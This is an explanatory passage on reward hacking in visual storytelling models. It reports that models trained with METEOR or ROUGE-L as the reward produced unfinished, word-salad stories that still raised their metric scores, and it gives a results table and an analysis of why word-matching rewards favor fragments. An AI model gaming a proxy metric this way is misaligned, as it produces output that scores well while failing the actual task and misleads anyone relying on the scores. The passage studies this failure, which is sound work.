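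In visual storytelling, a model writes a short story about five photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, trained the same model with each of four metrics as the reward. The METEOR-trained model's story begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the." Its other four sentences also end in "the", including "They were to be in the."

The model writes a separate passage for each photograph and then joins them, so these are five unfinished endings rather than one story that a length cap cut off.

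| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

The METEOR model reached an average METEOR score of 40.2, up from 34.8. METEOR mainly matches single words, and words such as "the", "to" and "of" occur in almost any story. As a result, the BLEU score for single words rose, while the score that includes four-word sequences fell by half.

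The ROUGE-L model did even worse, repeating "we the was a . and to the ." ROUGE-L allows other words between matching words, so a string of common words can match without forming a phrase.

Training on CIDEr did not cause a similar collapse in storytelling, and the CIDEr score fell from 8.7 to 8.1. Wang and colleagues explain that people write very different stories about the same photographs, so even sensible stories often score close to zero. On COCO, a fragment raised an affected caption's score by roughly 12%. A 12% gain on a storytelling score of 0.087 (8.7 when multiplied by 100) is only about 0.01, less than a tenth of the gain on COCO, so training would reward fragments very little.

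Despite the stable scores, people found the CIDEr model's stories less convincing as human writing than those from the model trained only with cross-entropy. In a test that paired each machine story with a human one, they mistook the CIDEr model's story for the human one 13.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the cross-entropy model.

These results support an explanation that extends beyond CIDEr. A reward that counts matching words can favor unfinished text whenever it gives credit for common words and does not penalize missing ones. Paulus and colleagues' summarizer, which ended a summary with "And." after training on ROUGE-L, fits this explanation.

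CIDEr's longer n-grams keep most of a caption readable, so the errors are often confined to the ending. METEOR and ROUGE-L do less to prevent errors, and stories optimized for them also break down mid-sentence, as in "to be a of the".

The end-token remedy relies on rare sequences such as "the + end", so it would not work for ROUGE-L. A final end token would lengthen the matching sequence by one token whatever word came before it, giving an unfinished sentence the same extra match as a finished one.
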